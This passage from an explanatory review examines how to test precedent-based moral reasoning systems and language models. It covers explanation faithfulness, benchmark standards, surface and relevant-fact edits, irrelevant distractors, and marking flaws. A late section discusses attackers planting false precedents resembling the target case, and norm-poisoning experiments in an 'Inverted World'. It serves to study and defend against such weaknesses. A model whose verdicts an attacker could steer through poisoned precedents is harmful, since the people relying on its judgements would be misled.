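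Letting the model depart from the precedents avoids automatic copying, but makes it harder to know whether they influenced its answer. In the credit card experiment, the language model sometimes counted the features for and against the applicant, despite instructions not to consider which side a feature favoured. A precedent may therefore appear in the prompt or in the model's explanation without having influenced the answer.

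The Court study found a similar gap between explanations and results. Engel and colleagues had other language models grade the quality of each legal argument, and better arguments were only weakly associated with correct predictions. Given similar passages, Gemini 3 Pro produced higher-rated arguments than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.73 against 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1), but it predicted about 6 of the 13 outcomes correctly, while Claude predicted all 13. A persuasive discussion of precedents is therefore poor evidence that the verdict is right, although the stated reasons may still have influenced the answers.

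In Case Law Grounding, the selected precedents determine the decision because a program computes it from them, but the model's reasons for selecting them remain hidden. *ABDA-NL* (2026) describes a system that extends this use of a program to whole arguments. A logical program works out which conclusions follow from a set of facts and rules, while a language model translates plain English into formal statements and explains the outcome. The developers accept a model only if it passes every question in a test suite on every repetition. Each quotation must appear word for word in the source documents, and each conclusion the model reports must match the program's.

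Checks like these can catch an explanation that contradicts the decision, but they cannot supply a fact missing from the description, such as the shielding in the thrown-guest case.

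## Testing a system and recognising its errors

Researchers must decide which answers are right before they can count a system's errors, and those described so far have used several standards. For MoralDM the standard was the majority's answer in a survey, and for SIROCCO it was an engineering board's citations. Many recent tests use posts from r/AmItheAsshole, where Reddit users vote on who was at fault. For fables, the standard can be the moral the author attached.

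### Which answer counts as right

Matching one of these standards does not necessarily show that a system has judged a story well. *MORABLES*, a test for language models by Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues (2025), includes the fable of the wolf and the crane, with the moral "Expect no reward for serving the wicked." Because this is advice for the crane, a model could choose it correctly without working out that the wolf had broken a promise. Authors' morals can also reflect outdated values, and Marcuzzo and colleagues rewrote those that did.

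In *Beyond Verdicts*, a review presented at the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in 2026, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar raise a more basic objection to scoring moral verdicts as right or wrong. They examined 69 papers that test the moral competence of language models. In 52 of them, researchers compared the models' answers with a reference standard. The reviewers argue that reasonable people disagree about most moral problems above a certain level of complexity, so these problems have no single right answer to compare with. Voting does not solve this, because different ways of combining opinions give different results, and the combined opinion can contradict itself.

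In an invented example of such a contradiction, three panel members are judging an engineer who kept quiet about a hazard. They agree that he acted wrongly only if he both knew about the hazard and had a duty to report it.

| | Did he know? | Did he have a duty? | Did he act wrongly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | yes | yes | yes |
| Second member | yes | no | no |
| Third member | no | yes | no |
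| Majority | yes | yes | no |

A case library that stored the majority's answer to each question would contain every reason for condemning the engineer, but also a verdict that clears him.

Snoswell and colleagues would rather test whether a system is reasonable. A reasonable system, as they define it, gives verdicts within an acceptable range, gives adequate reasons for them, treats morally similar cases alike, and makes only understandable mistakes. Only ten of the 69 papers assessed whether verdicts were reasonable in this sense.

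Agreed verdicts are still useful. The reviewers make an exception for "extreme cases", and a system that approves of poisoning an aunt for her money is faulty under any plausible moral theory. A system that reasons from precedents also has a narrower task than a general moral adviser. If a hospital's ethics committee has decided 200 cases, a builder can test whether the system extends those decisions as the committee would, even if another hospital's committee would have decided differently. Where the committee was split, the builder can accept either answer and test only for consistency.

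However, agreed cases are mostly easy, so a perfect score on them is weak evidence that a system can judge the dilemmas on which people might want advice.

### Six tests

The table lists tests that a builder can run on any system that judges cases by comparison.

| Test | What the builder does | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out cases | Hides the verdicts of some cases and has the system predict them from the rest | There is a fault, but it could be at any stage |
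| Confusable pairs | Uses two similar stories with opposite verdicts | The system copies the verdict of whichever story looks most alike |
| Surface edit | Changes names, setting or wording and nothing else | The verdict depends on details that should not matter |
| One relevant change | Changes a single fact so that the opposite verdict is right | The system misses that fact or gives it too little weight |
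| Wrong cases | Adds cases with false verdicts to the library | A few bad precedents can decide the outcome |
| No applicable case | Removes every precedent that fits | The system uses its best match however poor it is |

Holding out cases is the usual test and the easiest to pass for the wrong reason. If the library contains a near-copy of the held-out case, the system only has to find it. Patterns in how people wrote the cases can also give the answer away. *Moral Stories* (2020) describes an example in its own collection of stories, which later supplied some of Delphi's training data. The crowd workers who wrote the stories tended to give moral actions good consequences and immoral actions bad ones. A program given only an action and its consequences classified the action as moral or immoral correctly 98–99% of the time, so it could succeed by recognising whether the consequences were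 good.

Changing one relevant fact can expose a shortcut of this kind. *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling* describes edits, some only three to five words long, that reversed the right answer for the same stories. One classifier's accuracy fell from 99.8% to as low as 51% on the edited stories, about what guessing would achieve.

A builder needs to run this test together with the surface edits, because a system that always answers "wrong" never changes its verdict when the names change and so passes the surface test. Blass and Forbus's eight confusable dilemmas partly combine the two tests.

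### A worked example

Suppose two systems judge the same 50 cases, each with an agreed verdict. The builder reruns every case unchanged, then with a surface edit, then with one relevant fact changed so that the opposite verdict is right. Finally, the builder restores the original cases and removes every precedent that fits them. All the counts below are invented.

| Result, out of 50 | System A | System B |
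|---|---|---|
| Right on the original case | 45 | 41 |
| Changes its verdict when run again unchanged | 0 | 2 |
| Changes its verdict after a surface edit | 12 | 3 |
| Right after the relevant change | 13 | 38 |
| Right both before and after the relevant change | 9 | 34 |
| Says "no applicable case" when a precedent fits | 0 | 5 |
| Says "no applicable case" when none fits | 4 | 33 |

An ordinary benchmark would rank System A first because it reports only the first row. But System A gets both versions right in only nine pairs, fewer than the 12 or 13 expected from tossing a coin. In 36 pairs, it was right at first and wrong after the decisive fact changed. It also changed 12 verdicts because of surface edits, but none when the text stayed the same. System B changed three verdicts after surface edits, barely more than the two it changed when the text stayed the same.

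The last two rows should be read together because a system could score 50 on the final test by never giving a verdict. System B withholds a verdict when it should, but it also does so in five cases that it had the precedents to decide.

To find out which stage is at fault, the builder can correct the stages one at a time. Suppose a person rewrites the descriptions for System A's 36 failures, and this fixes seven of them. Putting the right precedent on the shortlist by hand fixes another 21. In the remaining eight, the system had a good description and a good precedent but still gave the wrong verdict, so the fault lies in the matching or in how the system draws a verdict from the match. Most of System A's failures therefore come from retrieval, and using a better language model to extract events would help little.

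### Choosing the moral of a fable

Marcuzzo and colleagues applied several of these tests to language models. They collected 709 fables and short tales, mostly from the Western tradition, and asked models to choose the right moral from five options. They designed each wrong option so that a model relying on a particular kind of shortcut would tend to choose it. One was the moral of another fable with similar characters. Another was a different fable's moral with traits of the current fable's characters inserted. GPT-4o wrote the other two, one from the characters' traits alone and one from the opening of the story.

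Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, choosing the right moral 84.8% of the time, followed by GPT-4o at 84.0%. Guessing would score 20%. Both models' most common mistake was to choose the moral based on the opening, apparently without taking the ending into account. The newest models in the study dated from early 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. Higher scores from newer models would also be hard to interpret, because many of these fables and their morals are probably in the training data.

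The edited versions of the test are more informative. The researchers swapped characters for similar ones, inserted traits from another fable, and added empty sentences such as "A fact is a fact" at the beginning or end. They also added a wrong moral to match each set of inserted traits or empty sentences.

| Change to the fables | GPT-4o's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 84.0 |
| Different characters | 82.2 |
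| Empty sentences at both ends | 75.7 |
| All the changes together | 71.7 |

The largest loss was 12.3 percentage points. With all the changes applied, GPT-4o chose one of the planted morals about 11% of the time, which accounts for most of the loss. The empty sentences caused a larger loss than the new characters. This may be partly because many printed fables end with their moral, so a model could reasonably give extra weight to the last line.

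In another version, the researchers replaced the right moral with "None of the other options", which was then always the correct answer. GPT-4o did best, with 30.1%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only 17.3%. The researchers had also asked the models about each moral separately, as a true-or-false question. In about 21% of GPT-4o's wrong answers and 38% of Claude's, the model chose a moral it had labelled false, apparently because it tended to avoid the "none" option. In the rest, it had labelled the wrong moral true.

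Both faults would cause trouble in a case library. A model that accepts loosely related morals may also accept loosely related precedents. A model that tends not to choose "none" may apply the least bad precedent even after judging that it does not fit. Asking about each precedent separately, as Chen and Zhang did in Case Law Grounding, avoids the second problem but not the first.

### Irrelevant details

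Fables are short and tidy, but people asking for a moral judgement often include irrelevant details. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, tested the effect of such details with 30 short texts and 30 images, a third of each pleasant, a third neutral and a third unpleasant. A pleasant text might describe a picnic, and an unpleasant one a foul smell. The researchers added each text to the start of moral questions from three existing collections and measured how the probabilities of the models' answers changed.

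The effects were sometimes large. In clear-cut cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant texts made a small Llama model about 30 percentage points less likely to choose the moral option. At most nine points of that drop came from the unpleasantness, because neutral texts also lowered the figure. Emotional content clearly mattered in everyday situations. A small Gemma model became 48 points more likely to call an action wrong after an unpleasant text, and the gap between unpleasant and neutral texts was even larger.

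Three of the four main models had only three or four billion parameters. The effects were consistently smaller for the fourth, GPT-4.1, and may be smaller still for current models. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help.

These results matter for reasoning from precedents because retrieved cases are also stories placed before a question, and many would be about killing or betrayal. *Bad company corrupts good morals* (2026) reports that negative stories made several models' moral decisions less accurate but hardly affected some others, such as Nemotron-49B. The stories in these two studies were not precedents, so we can only guess whether retrieved cases would have the same effect. A builder could test this by replacing the retrieved cases with equally grim but irrelevant ones and seeing whether the verdict changes.

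### Telling the same story differently

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, counted changed verdicts directly. They took 2,939 dilemmas from r/AmItheAsshole and had one language model rewrite them in 11 ways. Four others then judged who was at fault: GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B. Two people checked 100 of the rewritten dilemmas and found that all of them preserved the central conflict.

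The researchers also ran the original dilemmas three times to see how often a model's answers varied between runs. This noise floor, the amount of change to expect even when the input is identical, ranged from 4% to 13% across models.

| Change | Verdicts that changed (%) |
|---|---|
| Surface edits, such as a different location | 7.5 |
| Short persuasive remarks | 10.8 |
| Different point of view | 24.3 |
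| Same dilemma, explanation requested before the verdict | 22.8 |
| Same dilemma, instructions moved to the system prompt | 22.5 |
| Same dilemma, no instructions at all | 55.0 |

The surface edits made no more difference than chance. Without the noise floor, 7.5% would have looked like a sign of fragility.

The figure for point of view combines the results for a third-person version and a first-person version. The third-person version changed 27.3% of verdicts. The first-person version changed 21.3%, even though the original posts were already in the first person and the rewriting mainly removed the forum's own language. Much of the effect may therefore come from no longer presenting the dilemma as a post on that forum, where readers have their own habits of assigning blame. That is still a problem for a case library, which may mix forum posts with court summaries and newspaper reports.

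Persuasive remarks sometimes had the opposite of the intended effect. In one dilemma, a man questioned his girlfriend's choice to drink tea because caffeine made her anxious. When he ended by saying he did not think he had done anything wrong, three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him.

How the researchers asked for a verdict mattered more than most changes to the story. The 55% is less certain than the other figures, because without instructions the models gave free-form advice, which another model had to convert into a verdict. But moving the same instructions to a different part of the prompt should make almost no difference to a verdict. Someone testing a case library should therefore keep the prompt fixed while changing the library, then repeat the whole test with other prompts. Otherwise a better score could come from the prompt rather than the precedents.

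The stability of the verdicts also depended on the kind of dilemma. Edits to the story changed 54% of the verdicts that nobody was at fault, but only 9% of those that blamed the other person. A single average would hide this difference, and a library made up mostly of stories in which the other person is clearly at fault would make a system look more stable than it is.

### Naming the relevant facts

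In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They generated 1,000 cases and added irrelevant details, emotional texts or unrelated chat histories. They asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of each case, with and without the additions, and compared the lists using embeddings.

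The number of features often changed, but their content stayed similar. Average similarity between the clean and noisy versions was 0.80 to 0.86, compared with about 0.61 between lists for unrelated cases. One advantage of this method is that nobody has to decide which features are correct.

For the same reason, a stable list may be a bad one. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that a model could get a perfect score by giving the same vague list every time. Beating the similarity of unrelated cases is also easy. A list for the thrown-guest case could omit the one feature that matters, that the victim's body shields the others, and still closely resemble the original list. A model may also list the same features but weigh them differently, so these results do not contradict van Nuenen and Sachdeva's finding that verdicts change.

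### When the verdict should change

Some changes to a story are supposed to affect the verdict. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) started with 302 dilemmas in which somebody could break a moral rule, and created up to three new versions of each. One spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, one described the victims' suffering vividly, and one replaced a stranger with a friend or relative. Most of the 22 models they tested became 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to choose the action that broke the rule.

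The study also surveyed 132 people about 20 of the dilemmas. Their judgements shifted in the same direction as the models'. Changing the relationship had the largest effect on people, at 12.2 points, and spelling out the benefits had the smallest, at 8.3, whereas most models responded most strongly to the benefits. A model that agreed with people about the original dilemmas did not necessarily respond to the changes as they did, so agreement on a fixed set of cases is weak evidence that a model will still agree with people when the facts change.

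Whether these shifts are errors depends on a moral question that the experiment cannot settle. Many people think they may do more for their own child than for a stranger, while a strict utilitarian would treat the relationship as a surface detail. The builder of a case library has to answer this question before assigning changes of relationship to the surface test or the relevant-change test. Sauter and Schirmer also had no control versions with irrelevant additions, so, given what Shaw and colleagues found, some of the shift might have come from adding any words at all.

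### Faults in the marking

A flaw in the test can also cause a low score. In MoReBench, another collection of moral dilemmas, philosophers listed criteria for a good analysis of each case, and even the best models' answers satisfied only about 60–75% of them. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that this underestimates the models, because the philosophers were asked to list everything that mattered while the models were asked to write an essay, and a good essay leaves some of those things out. (Lazar also co-wrote *Beyond Verdicts*.)

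When Zhu and Lazar gave three leading models the philosophers' task, the models' lists covered 83.6–89.0% of the philosophers' points. Many of the original criteria were also stricter than the benchmark's guidelines allowed. For example, a single criterion might require an answer to mention a consideration and explain how it affected the conclusion. After GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote the 44% of criteria that were too specific, the average score for 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

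The criticism of the marking is convincing, but the new scores are less so. More general criteria are easier for any answer to satisfy, good or bad. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored 89.0 on the rewritten test, almost the same as GPT-5.4. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models can identify most of what is morally relevant, but the test may have become too easy to distinguish between the models. They accept that a model that does well on structured dilemmas like these may still be misled by irrelevant framing in messier ones.

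Builders should read a system's failures before trying to fix them, because the mistake may be in the marking scheme. If an explanation of the thrown-guest case is marked wrong for omitting the phrase "as a means", even though it notes that the victim's body shields the others, the marking scheme needs correcting rather than the system.

### Wrong cases in the library

The damage a false precedent does depends on how the system reaches its verdict. If the system copies the closest match, a single false case can change the verdict by being that match. If it takes a majority vote of 15 precedents and the result is ten to five, reversing three of the ten verdicts changes the result to seven to eight. A few random errors in a library of 1,000 cases would rarely fall on three of those ten, so testing only with random errors would make the system look safer than it is. The builder should also test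 it with false cases that closely resemble the target, since an attacker would choose those.

The closest experiment used a program that learns general norms instead of storing cases. In *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms*, Olson and Forbus (2023) taught it in what they called the "Inverted World", where every lesson was reversed, so hitting people and eating with one's fingers were obligatory. Olson had argued earlier that asking "what if the data said otherwise?" is a reasonable way to test whether a system just repeats what others tell it.

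One version of the program had five built-in principles. Four prohibited harming others, treating them unfairly, restricting their freedom and blocking their access to resources. The fifth required helping others. The program ignored any lesson that conflicted with something it could derive from these principles. For instance, it classified kicking a dog as harming an agent, so no number of lessons could make it judge that kicking dogs was good.

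| Questions answered correctly | With principles | Without principles |
|---|---|---|
| All moral questions | 28 of 34 | 0 of 34 |
| Based on a prohibition | 27 of 27 | 0 of 27 |
| Based on the duty to help | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Conventions | 74 of 75 | 75 of 75 |

The correct answer for a convention was whatever the Inverted World taught, because Olson and Forbus regard customs such as table manners as a matter for each society. The principles protected most of the moral judgements while still letting the program learn every local convention but one. The exception was talking back to a teacher, which the program classed as harm.

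The general duty to help gave little protection because such a duty does not make each particular way of helping obligatory, whereas a ban on all harm forbids each particular way of harming somebody. The program therefore had no grounds for rejecting the lesson that one should not help an injured person.

The experiment favoured the principles in some respects. Where earlier studies disagreed about whether something was a moral matter or a convention, Olson and Forbus chose the label that fitted their principles. They also added missing concepts to the program's knowledge by hand. Every question was about a simple act such as stealing or hitting, with no competing reason to do it.

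Dilemmas are harder to protect in this way. Olson and Forbus acknowledge that a surgeon's duty to cure a patient can conflict with the ban on harm, and suggest that a program might compare degrees of harm, as MoralDM does. Without an addition like this, the ban would forbid both throws in the bomb cases. The program would then reject a correct precedent because of the same principle that blocked false lessons about hitting people.
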